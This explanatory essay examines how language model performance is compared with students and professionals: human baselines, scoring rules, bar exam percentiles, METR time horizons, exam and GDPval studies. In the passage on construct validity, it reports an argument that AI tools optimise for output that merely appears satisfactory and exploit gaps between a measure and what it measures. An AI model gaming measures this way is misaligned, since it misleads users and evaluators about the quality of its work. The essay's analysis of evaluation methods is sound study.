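# Comparing language model reasoning with student and expert work

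## What it means to say that a model reasons like a student or an expert

Language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, write proofs, essays and legal memos, as students and professionals do. People often describe the quality of this output by saying that the model reasons like a student or like an expert. For example, in September 2024 Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried o1, a new OpenAI model that worked through intermediate steps before it answered. Tao wrote in a post that the experience was like advising a "mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student". In the version of the post that Willison (2024) copied to a blog on 15 September, Tao said that earlier models had been closer to a student who really was incompetent.

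That verdict is out of date. Two years later, Tao and 24 other Fields medallists declared in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026) that language models can solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of Claude (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day after its release.

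The old remark is still worth analyzing because most later claims of this kind have the same structure, and few are as detailed.

### The six parts of a comparison

A claim that a model reasons like some group of people has six parts: the tasks, the reference group (the people whose work is compared with the model's), the conditions under which the model and the people worked, the judge, the scoring rule, and the inference from performance on these tasks to an ability. If the speaker leaves one out, readers will make different assumptions about it.

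Tao was most specific about the three tasks he gave o1, whose results the technology news site The Stack reported. The first was a vaguely worded question that a person could answer by finding the right theorem in the literature and applying it. Earlier models had mentioned some relevant concepts and made up the details, but o1 found Cramér's theorem and gave a perfectly good answer. On a harder problem, in complex analysis, o1 reached a correct and well-written solution only after many hints, did not come up with the key ideas unaided, and made some significant mistakes. Tao also asked for a result in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check a proof, and o1 made a sensible start at breaking the problem down. A single grade covers these rather different outcomes. The comparison to a mediocre student fits the complex analysis problem best, since o1 did well at identifying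 the right theorem from a vague description.

Tao said much less about the reference group. He did not specify which university or year of study he meant by "graduate student", and he reported no student's attempt at the same three problems. The comparison therefore had no human baseline, which is the measured performance of people on the tasks that the model faces. Tao presumably relied on his memory of students. Graduate students also do much more than solve set problems. *Mathematics Graduate Training in the Age of AI* (2026), a paper on what doctoral programmes should assess, lists, among other things, formulating precise questions, choosing examples and counterexamples, assessing proofs and taking part in a research community. It also names the usual hurdles, from qualifying examinations to the dissertation and its defence. Three conversations with o1 covered only a small part of this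 work.

Tao saw the difficulty within days and apologised for it. In a follow-up post, he explained that students can't be ranked on a single fixed scale of competence. Helping with an existing research project is a fairly minor part of graduate study, and a student who is poor at it may still become the more successful mathematician through, for example, creativity or clear exposition. He added that students improve over the years, while each individual model stays largely the same. He amended his original remark to compare o1 with a "static simulation of" a graduate student. An adviser who calls a first-year student mediocre is partly making a forecast and expects to revise it, whereas the same word applied to a fixed model describes only how it performed over a few days in September.

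Tao disclosed the hints and prodding the model received, but not how much help a mediocre student would have needed on the same problem, and the difference can be large. In a later post about the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, he argued that AI capability is not a single quantity, because it can vary by several orders of magnitude with the resources and assistance people give the tool and the way they report the results. Olympiad contestants get four and a half hours on each of two days to solve three problems a day with pen and paper, and they cannot communicate with teammates or their team leader. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* reports that some AI entrants that year submitted answers in Lean so that a program could check the reasoning for errors, a tool the human contestants did not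 have. The prompts, tools and effort that testers use to bring out a model's best performance are usually called elicitation, and a score means little unless readers know how much elicitation was involved.

Tao was the only judge, and he knew that the work came from a machine. Few people are better qualified to assess it, but a single opinion leaves the reliability of both the grade and o1's performance unknown. A second mathematician, or Tao a month later, might grade the same conversation differently. If Tao gave o1 the same problem in a new conversation, it might also do better or worse, since a model can give a different answer each time. Even perfect agreement among judges about one transcript would not show how well o1 would do in the next.

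Tao also did not state a scoring rule, beyond using labels ranging from incompetent through mediocre to competent. A more formal grader might use a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached. Suppose a rubric for the complex analysis problem gave four points for finding the key idea unaided, two for a complete argument and one for a clear write-up. o1 would do badly because it would lose the four points for the key idea. If those four points went to the write-up instead, the same conversation would earn a respectable mark. The weights reflect a view of what good mathematics is, so anyone who disputes that view can dispute the grade. Another option is pairwise comparison, in which the judge sees two pieces of work and says only which is better. Judges often find this easier than awarding points, but it only ranks the work, so a wrong proof can still win if the other proof is worse.

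### From the tasks to an ability

The remaining part is the step from performance on some tasks to a general statement about reasoning. This step depends on construct validity, which is how far a score reflects the ability it is supposed to measure. Tao made only a modest inference in the post, predicting that after one or two further rounds of improvement, and with other software attached, a model might reach the level of a competent graduate student and be of real use in research. The claim that a model "reasons like a graduate student" needs more evidence than this prediction about usefulness, because it describes what goes on when the model works.

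Examiners routinely infer a human candidate's general ability from a few good answers. They are usually right, because the abilities an examination leaves out tend to accompany those it tests. A student who can prove a hard theorem can usually also explain it and spot a flawed version. Tao (2026) makes a related point about the profession's aims in *Mathematics in the age of AI*. Solving problems, building theories and training people used to advance together, so mathematicians could use progress in one as a proxy for progress in the others. Tao argues that AI tools weaken this link because they optimise for output that appears satisfactory and are unusually good at finding gaps between a measure and what it is meant to measure. If that is right, experience with people does not justify inferring a model's general ability from a few good answers, and fresh evidence is needed.

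Somebody who only wants the tasks done doesn't need to infer anything wider from a model's success, and a correct proof is correct however it was found. Success on many different kinds of task also makes the wider inference more plausible than success on three. But even a comparison with people leaves much unexplained. In a competition run by the research group Epoch AI, the model o4-mini outperformed the average team of mathematicians. Epoch AI's *Beyond benchmark scores* nevertheless concedes that such numbers give limited insight into what the models can do and why. It describes how the group asked fourteen mathematicians to read 29 records of the step-by-step reasoning of a related model, o3-mini-high.

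The First Proof project, by contrast, specifies most of what such a comparison needs. Tao singles it out from a body of evidence that mostly lacks controlled conditions. The project collects research problems in batches of ten from working mathematicians who know the solutions and have never posted them online. For the second batch, it tested four AI systems, using models publicly available on 28 May 2026, and expert referees judged the answers for correctness and exposition. To pass, a solution had to be essentially flawless or need only minor revisions. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system's solution received at least one passing grade, at a computing cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. Seven is the combined total for the four systems, so any one of them may have solved fewer. The project measured the systems against what referees accept and did not compare them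 with a reference group of people.

### Ranking against people and meeting a standard

Specialists in educational testing have long distinguished these two ways of reading a score. *Popham on the Types of Test* explains that in norm-referenced measurement, a score gets its meaning from the scores of an earlier group of test takers, the norm group. For example, someone at the 90th percentile did better than about 90 per cent of that group. Criterion-referenced measurement compares the score with a fixed standard, such as a pass mark. The American Board of Radiology's *Criterion-Referenced Scoring Compares Performance to a Standard* gives the example of a driving test, where the examiner wants to know whether a person can drive safely, regardless of how other candidates drove. ASCD's *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* traces the idea to a 1963 article by Robert Glaser, a professor at Pittsburgh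 who had tested trainee bomber crews during the Second World War with methods designed chiefly to compare the trainees with one another.

A model can outscore nearly all students and still fall short of a fixed standard, as an invented example shows. A model and 200 second-year pharmacy students each work through 50 dosage calculations. The model gets 42 right and 184 of the students get fewer, which puts the model at the 92nd percentile. But the hospital that set the test requires a score of at least 49 to prepare doses unsupervised, so the model fails, seven short of the pass mark. If the hospital replaces the students with 200 practising pharmacists, most of whom score 49 or 50, the model drops to near the bottom of the ranking, even though its score and the pass mark are unchanged.

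The Center for Assessment's *Norm-referenced and Criterion-referenced* gives the example of a pupil named Mary, who is in the top tenth of her year but not of her own class. Neither rank is enough to tell whether she is ready for the next mathematics course.

Some human benchmarks combine a rank with a fixed standard. An Olympiad gold medal requires a set score, which in 2025 was 35 points out of 42, the equivalent of five perfect answers to six problems. But the jury sets the medal cutoffs each year, aiming for a target share of contestants, and that year 67 of 630 won gold. A model that scores 35 has therefore met a cutoff that depends on how that year's contestants did. Tao's remark also combines the two. "Mediocre" is a rank among graduate students, while being of use in research is a standard, and the middle of the ranking may not coincide with the threshold of usefulness.

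In the chapters that follow, "calibrating" a model means placing it on a human scale, by rank or by standard. Machine learning researchers more often use the word for the match between stated probabilities and outcomes. In that sense, a forecaster is well calibrated if about 70 per cent of the things it rates 70 per cent likely turn out true. The two senses are independent. A model that answers three in ten examination questions correctly and attaches 30 per cent confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated in the probability sense, but it may still rank below the whole class.

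### Informal benchmarks

A benchmark is a set of tasks on which people compare models. Tao's trial was an informal benchmark, meaning a small or loosely standardised comparison of model output with human work. Informal benchmarks range from a single expert's afternoon with a chatbot to a set of tasks that several people grade without knowing who or what wrote the answers. *A set of 20 handcrafted problems* (Davis, 2025) falls between the two. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, gave three variants of ChatGPT twenty of his own questions from high-school and early university mathematics. He designed the questions to be slightly unusual but fairly easy for a college mathematics student, so the human side of the comparison comes from how he designed them.

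Much of the appeal of informal trials is that they are quick and take little effort. Tao judged o1 within days of its release, whereas First Proof has to find unpublished research problems and referees willing to read the answers. Informal trials can also assess work that has no answer key, such as a research plan or a supervisor's advice to a struggling student, because a person who knows the field can read two pages of either and form a view.

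Such verdicts are especially weak evidence when used together to show progress. OpenAI's *Terence Tao*, a page on the company's training site, sets the 2024 remark beside Tao's judgement in March 2026 that models were "ready for primetime" in mathematics and theoretical physics. Models improved a lot between those dates, but the two phrases can't measure how much, because the first places a model among graduate students based on three tasks and the second doesn't mention any group of people. Tao also complains that much of the public evidence on AI in mathematics reports successes but not failures, and often omits the number of attempts, the amount of human help and the chance that a solution was already in the literature. Informal trials are especially prone to selective reporting because they take only an afternoon to run and nobody expects to hear about the ones that went badly.

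## Choosing the people a model is compared with

"Student" and "expert" each cover a wide range of ability. A medical student may be in the first term or a month from qualifying, and an expert may be someone with a licence, someone with ten years in the job, or one of the best few people in the world. The words refer to a definite level of performance only once someone has chosen a reference group and measured how its members do on the task. For example, OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and reported its score on a simulated bar exam. That same score has been given at least four ranks, from the top tenth to just below the middle, depending on the comparison group.

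### What a human baseline has to specify

Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers often call models "super-human" based on human baselines that can't support the claim. They drew on measurement theory and AI evaluation research to recommend how to design, run and report baselines, and turned these recommendations into a checklist. They applied it to 115 published baselines and concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to measure differences between people and models robustly.

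A human baseline has mostly the same requirements as any other study of people. Researchers have to say which population they mean and how they sampled it, since colleagues who volunteer are unlikely to represent their whole profession. They also need enough people. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, the average of five people has a standard error of about 11 points, so a model that beats that average by 10 may not be better than the population average. With a hundred people, the standard error falls to 2.5 points.

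People's preparation and incentives also affect their scores. Someone who has practised a test's format will usually outscore an equally able person who is new to it. A flat fee gives people a reason to finish quickly, while a bonus for correct answers gives them a reason to check their work. Time limits and access to tools affect performance too. Programmers work more slowly without web search, and if they secretly use a chatbot, their results can no longer serve as a human baseline.

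Published reports seldom describe the conditions under which people were tested. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 benchmark reports for models that answer questions about images. Of these, 49 have a human baseline and 47 give it a numerical score, but only one states a time limit for the people and only one states their screen resolution. For the other 48 baselines, a reader can't tell whether people had ten seconds per picture or an hour. On questions that depend on a small detail, that difference in time could account for much of any gap between people and a model.

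Developers can supply missing details about a human baseline with little effort. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of models' chemical and biological capabilities, they should report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, the conditions and resources they had, and any differences between the human test and the model's. Developers without a human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible. These details let readers see which group a model has outperformed, though they don't make a weak baseline stronger.

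### GPT-4's rank on the bar exam

When OpenAI launched GPT-4, it claimed that the model had passed a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, a licensing test that many American states use, with a score around the top 10 per cent of test takers. The exam is worth 400 points, half for multiple-choice questions and half for essays and practical writing tasks. The most common pass mark is 270. GPT-4 reportedly scored 298, with 158 on multiple choice and 140 on writing.

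Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, tried to find the source of GPT-4's reported percentile. OpenAI's technical report cited no source for it, and the body that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles. The researchers who ran the simulated exam had mentioned in a footnote to a draft that GPT-4 would approach the 90th percentile on a chart from a recent sitting. Martínez found a chart from the February 2019 Illinois bar exam that gives roughly this result.

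Most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July, and repeaters score much lower than first-time takers. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeaters. On the Illinois charts, the median candidate scored about 264 in February, below the usual pass mark, and about 282 in July.

Martínez kept the score of 298 and changed the group:

| Reference group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Writing |
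|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates, Illinois | about 90th percentile | about 95th | about 69th |
| July candidates, Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

Official charts supply the first two rows. The last two are estimates, because nobody publishes the spread of first-timers' scores. Martínez assumed that the scores follow a normal distribution, took the published first-timer average of 143.8 on multiple choice, and doubled it to get 287.6 for the whole exam. He then worked back to a standard deviation from New York's pass rate and pass mark. To get the last row he removed everyone below 270. On his figures about 31 per cent of first-timers fall below that mark and 62 per cent fall below GPT-4. So of every 69 who passed, 31 scored lower than GPT-4, which is 45 per cent. (His abstract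 gives the 48th percentile for this group. That is the value in his conversion table for a score of 300, so the difference is probably one of rounding the score.)

A different spread would change these ranks a little, but removing weaker candidates can only lower GPT-4's rank. VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the researchers who ran the original exam reject Martínez's conclusion. Their objection is fair at least about emphasis, since their paper was mostly about GPT-4's scaled score and how it compared with the average candidate's. Martínez replicated the multiple-choice part of that score. A score of 298 is a pass on every row of the table, so the dispute doesn't matter to anyone who only wants to know whether GPT-4 could score high enough for a licence.

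The right comparison group depends on the claim. In *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*, a New York State Bar Association article, Martínez says that first-time takers seem the most accurate comparison, because a candidate who fails and returns is counted twice, both times with a low score. If the percentile is meant to compare GPT-4 with an actual lawyer, he prefers those who passed. That argument is harder to accept in full, because those who passed are new or soon-to-be lawyers who have just spent weeks revising for this exam. A partner with twenty years in tax law might well score lower than they did if he or she took it without revising, but would not be a worse lawyer for it. So even the strictest comparison ranks GPT-4 among well-prepared beginners on a task that suits them.

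GPT-4's percentile falls most in the writing column, from the 69th to the 15th, and writing is closer to what lawyers do than multiple choice is. The writing column is also the least reliable, because the people who graded GPT-4's essays didn't report using the official rubric or having the training that bar examiners get.

The way the model was prompted mattered about as much as the choice of people to compare it with. Martínez ran the multiple-choice questions again with two new prompts. When the prompt simply asked it to answer the question, GPT-4 got 70.9 per cent right, which would put it at the 48th percentile among those who passed. With worked examples and more careful instructions, it got 79.5 per cent right, which would put it at the 82nd.

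### Twelve accountants and Claude Opus 5

The bar exam comparison took its human results from old score charts, but for a newer study the company Mercor hired people to do the tasks. Mercor sells evaluations of AI on professional work, and its *APEX Benchmarks* cover professional services, medicine and software engineering. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) describes how Mercor gave simplified versions of its accounting tasks to 12 certified public accountants, who hold the main American accounting qualification. They averaged about five and a half years of experience.

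Each accountant worked through four scenarios from a month-end close, when a business settles its books for the month. They had to search a company's working files for the right numbers, do the calculations and deliver a table of results. Mercor had planned to measure how much AI helped them. But the models alone scored perfectly, which left no room for improvement, so Barton compares the models working alone with accountants who didn't use AI.

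The accountants averaged about 37 per cent. Most of their attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours, with accuracy ranging from zero to about 90 per cent. Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, scored 100 per cent on all 20 of its attempts and finished each in under ten minutes. Barton estimates that each rubric criterion met cost $10.35 for the accountants, at the median American accountant's wage, and $0.21 for Claude. The lead was recent. GPT-4o had scored near zero on the same tasks, o3 passed the human average in the spring of 2025, and GPT-5 reached about 69 per cent. Some cheaper models still score below the accountants.

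Mercor has a commercial interest in people finding its benchmarks informative, and a headline about AI outperforming accountants is good advertising. But Barton also gives several reasons to be cautious about that headline. The tasks mostly tested attention to detail, searching through files and following instructions closely, which models do best, and left out client communication and asking the right questions. They also came from a benchmark that Mercor had built to stump models, and had picked up hidden requirements that compounded, so one overlooked number could ruin a score. Barton says the company considered not publishing at all because it feared people would misread the results.

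Barton calls the 12 accountants "junior", but the word doesn't fit people with a licence and five and a half years of experience very well. In large American accounting firms, people commonly reach a senior grade after two or three years. The task writers had expected a junior accountant to score 30 per cent and a mid-level one 55. The 12 scored 37 per cent, which is slightly better than expected if they were juniors. If they were mid-level, they fell 18 points short, perhaps because the task writers misjudged the difficulty or something about the set-up held people back. Claude easily beat both expected scores, so it comes out ahead whichever label is right. But a firm that reads "junior" will picture a recent graduate and may wrongly assume that its five-year staff would score much higher than 37 per cent.

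The small size of the group also makes that number less reliable. Swapping one accountant who scored 10 per cent for one who scored 90 would raise the average of 12 people by almost seven points. But no plausible swap of this kind would bring the average near 100, and Claude also beat the best accountant in the study.

Whether the conditions were fair depends on what the comparison is for. Neither the accountants nor Claude had colleagues to ask or accumulated knowledge of the company, so the comparison looks reasonably even as a test of who can do this task alone from a folder of unfamiliar files. But accountants closing the books normally know which supplier always invoices late, and somebody usually reviews their figures. One of the task writers told Barton that the traps were realistic but that "the conditions and the scoring are what drove the results", which seems right. The study gives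 strong evidence that Claude Opus 5 is better than licensed accountants at careful, isolated work on files. It gives much less evidence about how an accounting department would compare with a model doing the same month's close, and none about the parts of the job the tasks left out.

### Measuring tasks by the time people need

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, orders tasks by how long skilled people need for them. It then works out how far along that order a model can get, rather than ranking the model within a group of people.

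METR used 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking the shell script out of four file names, take a few seconds. One of the longer ones, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes about eight hours. METR hired professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, most of whom had attended one of the world's top 100 universities, and used its own staff for the tasks under a minute. On the main set of longer tasks, the contractors worked in the same software environment as the models, and METR recorded their screens to prevent cheating. They earned bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than other people.

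Each model then made about eight attempts at each task, and a program marked every attempt as a success or a failure. Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to the results:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the chance that the model succeeds, t is the time the task takes people, and β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), turns any number into a probability. The model's time horizon, h, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, because the expression in brackets is zero when t equals h, and σ(0) is one half.

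Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the leading model in the paper, had a 50 per cent horizon of 59 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of about 15. With natural logarithms, these figures imply a β close to 1, which simplifies the formula to p = h/(h + t). The model would then have a 33 per cent chance of succeeding on a two-hour task and an 11 per cent chance on an eight-hour one. It would reach 99 per cent only on tasks that take people about 36 seconds or less. METR doesn't publish a 99 per cent horizon, because measuring one properly would take many more tasks, and very short ones. METR (2026) also warns against treating the 50 per cent horizon as the length of task that can be safely delegated, since some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98 per cent or more.

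A one-hour horizon means that a model succeeds half the time on tasks that take an hour for the people who succeed at them, not that it equals a skilled person over an hour. METR calculates each task's length from successful human runs only, using the geometric mean. If one person finishes in an hour and another in four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. METR estimates that using the ordinary average would lengthen its tasks by about 25 per cent overall.

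Leaving out the failures matters because people failed often. On the two sets of longer tasks, only 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded. METR's method would give these people a time horizon of around an hour, which is far too short for professionals who complete week-long projects. METR's staff doubt this figure because they had set out to collect the times of successful attempts. People often gave up when they realised that a task would take too long, and moved on to earn speed bonuses on other tasks.

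That explanation is plausible, but it means the scale measures people's patience and incentives as well as their skill. It also means the recorded times may be too short, because the slowest people tended to drop out. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the models' horizons by 28 to 47 per cent.

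The comparison can also be biased in the models' favor, because METR's contractors were seeing each task for the first time, while most professionals know their own projects. When Kwa and colleagues took a small set of real problems from METR's own code, contractors needed 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, though both groups were skilled software engineers. The models' success rates fitted the contractors' times and were lower than the maintainers' times would predict. If that ratio held everywhere, a one-hour horizon based on contractors' times would be only 3 to 12 minutes based on maintainers' times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* accordingly recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that takes a new hire or a freelance contractor two hours.

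The time a task takes people is also only a rough guide to how hard it is for a model. METR reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) fits a more flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. On that curve, difficulty for the models hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but climbs steadily on either side of that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The shape of the curve also affects individual scores. METR (2026) found that, for recent models, other reasonable fits would cut the 50 per cent horizon by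 up to 35 per cent and could as much as double the 80 per cent horizon.

The scale is better at showing change. Kwa and colleagues found that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), reports that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months by November 2026, and that public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people it tested. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the models were weaker at judgment.

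A model with a horizon of 27 hours, more than three full working days, is clearly far beyond the one-hour models of early 2025, but its position on the human scale is less certain. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent under every variation tried, but that an error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 27-hour estimate could then mean anything from about 12 hours to 62. An error that lengthens every task in the same proportion doesn't affect the doubling time, because it shifts all the models' horizons together. The doubling time might be affected if METR had given its harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler could not test without more data. The doubling time may be enough for forecasting progress, but calibrating a model against people requires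 the horizon itself, which is subject to the full uncertainty in the human times.

The choice of tasks can also change the level. When METR enlarged its set to 228 tasks in January 2026, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* also reports that METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. Measuring human times for long tasks takes a lot of skilled work. Timing two people on each of forty week-long tasks would take 3,200 hours, more than the 2,529 hours behind all the human attempts in the original paper. As models move on to longer tasks, the comparison increasingly relies on estimates of how long people would take.

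## Building the tasks: examinations, coursework and professional work

Researchers comparing a language model with students or professionals must first choose or write the tasks. For student work, they can use an existing university examination or teaching material that comes with a sample answer. Professional work rarely comes as ready-made tasks, so researchers pay practitioners to turn parts of their own jobs into tasks. Each source leaves out some of the work it represents, which limits what researchers can conclude from a good score.

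### GPT-4 in the University of Reading's examinations

In the summer of 2023, Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues secretly submitted GPT-4's answers in five psychology examinations at the University of Reading (*A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, 2024). They did not need to write tasks or recruit people, because the university supplied the questions, students, markers and marking scheme.

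The examinations came from all three years of the degree, and students sat them at home with their notes, books and the internet. Three of the five asked for four short answers of up to 200 words each, within two and a half hours. The other two asked for a 1,500-word essay within eight hours. The university created 33 fake student accounts, and the researchers gave GPT-4 each question with a standard prompt that asked for references to academic literature. They removed reference lists and added basic formatting to the essays, but otherwise submitted the output unchanged. When two fake students had to answer the same question, the researchers generated a second answer. They never discarded an answer, so they couldn't pick the best. In total, they submitted 63 AI scripts alongside 1,134 from real students.

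The markers were academics and trained doctoral students who marked anonymously and didn't know about the experiment, although nearly all knew that students might use ChatGPT. They flagged four of the 63 AI scripts for suspected misconduct of any kind and mentioned AI in two of those cases, so 94 per cent went undetected. The other 59 scored on average just over five marks higher than the students' scripts, which is just over half of a ten-mark degree class.

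Scarfe and colleagues also report an 83.4 per cent chance that the AI scripts would outperform students. For each module, they drew a random group of students as large as the AI group, compared the two medians, and repeated this 100,000 times. The figure is therefore about groups, not the chance that one AI script beats one student. The median of 16 scripts varies much less than a single mark, so a modest lead is enough to give the AI group the higher median in almost every draw. This happened nearly 100 per cent of the time in four modules, but only 19 per cent of the time in the final-year module, which had just three GPT-4 scripts. The overall figure is close to the plain average of the five modules, so the final-year module accounts for almost all of the shortfall from 100. Scarfe and colleagues note that this exception would fit a weakness in abstract reasoning, but they are rightly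 wary of reading much into three essays.

This is strong evidence about those five examinations, because GPT-4 and the students answered the same questions and were marked in the same way. However, the researchers think it very likely that some of the real students' scripts also contained AI writing, so GPT-4 may have been compared with students who had some help from ChatGPT. They also used GPT-4 in about the simplest way possible, and a person who edited its answers might have got higher marks.

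The examinations leave out much of what a mark normally reflects. A student usually has to learn the course to write four good answers, but GPT-4 wrote its answers without taking it. It also didn't have to answer follow-up questions, run an experiment or write a dissertation.

There is little reason to think that markers would spot newer models more easily than GPT-4. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) found that people did no better than chance at telling a human from three current AI systems in short conversations when the systems had suitable prompts.

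### Business school cases

A 200-word answer leaves little room to analyse a complicated situation. Business schools try to teach that kind of analysis with cases. A case is a narrative about a real or invented organisation facing a decision. Students work out what it should do, and the instructor has a written solution to compare with their answers. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026) turned 238 licensed cases in 18 disciplines into BusinessCaseBench, a benchmark of 615 questions. One question asks for a valuation of a luxury carmaker at its public offering. Another asks whether a hospital's chief medical officer should promote an excellent clinician who clashes with the hospital's collaborative culture.

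The researchers built each question from the instructor's solution. Language models picked out questions that the solution explicitly answered and rewrote them as self-contained exam questions, and people checked every one. The researchers also turned each solution into a checklist rubric in which every criterion counts equally. The model under test read the whole case and answered in one go, without tools or a chance to ask for more information. A model grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then marked each criterion as met or not met.

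Patel and colleagues report two scores. If a question has k criteria and the model meets m of them, its partial-credit score is m/k. It gets credit for a complete answer only if m = k. Averaged over all 615 questions, the results were:

| Model | Partial credit | Complete answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 63.9% | 13.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 81.6% | 32.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.2% | 47.6% |
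| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.4% | 49.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.0% | 50.9% |

OpenAI's models gained 23 points of partial credit in the roughly two years between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-5.4. Claude Fable 5 was the newest and largest model in the study, but it did no better than Claude Sonnet 4.6. Patel and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's emphasis on software engineering may not help with this kind of work.

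The same set of answers can score 88 per cent if graded by the share of criteria met, but only 50 per cent if an answer must meet every criterion to count. The rubrics average nearly 14 criteria per question, so a strong answer can easily miss one. If a model met each of 14 criteria independently with a probability of 0.88, it would meet all 14 only about 17 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 met every criterion on about half the questions, which suggests that its misses are concentrated in particular questions. Averaged over GPT-5.4, Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, the share of answers that meet every criterion ranges from about 26 per cent in operations and service management to 82.5 per cent in decision analysis.

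No students answered the questions, so the scores only compare the models with the instructor's solution. A solution written for teaching probably covers more points than most individual students would raise. If so, a typical MBA student might give a complete answer much less than half the time, but that is a guess. The checklist also gives credit for included points without penalizing errors elsewhere, so a model could meet all 14 criteria and add an invented market figure without losing marks.

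### GDPval and the work of 44 occupations

GDPval, a benchmark from OpenAI, uses tasks from people's jobs. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 per cent of American GDP. Within each sector they looked for the five mostly digital occupations with the largest total wages, which gave them 44 occupations. They counted an occupation as mostly digital if at least 60 per cent of its tasks were digital, weighting tasks by relevance, importance and frequency. They used GPT-4o to do the sorting. In the later conference version, they explain that they didn't have the budget to cover every industry or occupation. GDPval therefore samples the kinds of desk work with the largest total wages, and covers little of the work of a plumber or a surgeon.

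The people who wrote OpenAI's tasks had at least four years of experience in their occupation, and 14 on average. Applicants had to get through a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz, and OpenAI accepted fewer than one in ten. Their former employers include Goldman Sachs, Massachusetts General Hospital and BBC News. The group was much more senior than the 12 accountants in Mercor's study.

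Each writer took a piece of work from their own experience and split it into a request and a deliverable. The request usually comes with reference files, and the deliverable might be a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a design drawing. A language model screened each submission for obvious problems, such as a task that appeared to need only five minutes. A general reviewer then checked it against the project's rules, and a reviewer from the same occupation checked that it was representative and that a colleague could complete it from the materials provided. A third reviewer worked with the writer until the task was good enough. Every task had at least three human reviews, and the average was five. The full set has 30 tasks for each occupation, or 1,320 in total. OpenAI published the requests and reference files for five tasks per occupation, or 220 in total. The experts estimated that the median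 public task takes five hours and the longest takes 100.

To score a model on the public set, OpenAI had other experts from the same occupation compare the model's deliverable with the human expert's, without labels, and pick the better one or call a tie. Each comparison took over an hour on average. OpenAI sampled every model three times on each task and had three people grade each sample, for 1,980 comparisons per model. Graders may still have guessed which deliverable came from a machine, because OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

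Claude Opus 4.1 was the best model in the 2025 results, and it won or tied 47.6 per cent of the time. The first version of the paper describes this as just over half the tasks, and the conference version corrects it to just under half.

Even a score of exactly 50 per cent wouldn't have meant the model was as good as the experts, because the measure counts every tie in the model's favour. A model that wins 30 comparisons out of 100, ties 20 and loses 50 would score 50 per cent, despite losing much more often than it wins. Epoch AI's page for the benchmark shows wins alone by default, with wins plus ties as an option. Each task also has one human deliverable, which came from the professional work behind the task. The expert who produced it may have had a small advantage over other experts because they knew from the start what the request was meant to produce. It would be useful to have a second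 expert do the same tasks and see how often that person wins or ties.

Scores rose quickly after that. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* (April 2026) reports that graders rated GPT-5.5's work as good as or better than the expert's in 84.9 per cent of comparisons. The figures for other models were 83.0 per cent for GPT-5.4, 80.3 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.5 Pro, a version that costs six times as much as GPT-5.5, scored slightly lower than the standard model, at 82.3. Differences of two or three points therefore probably don't mean much, but the rise since 2025 is far too large to dismiss.

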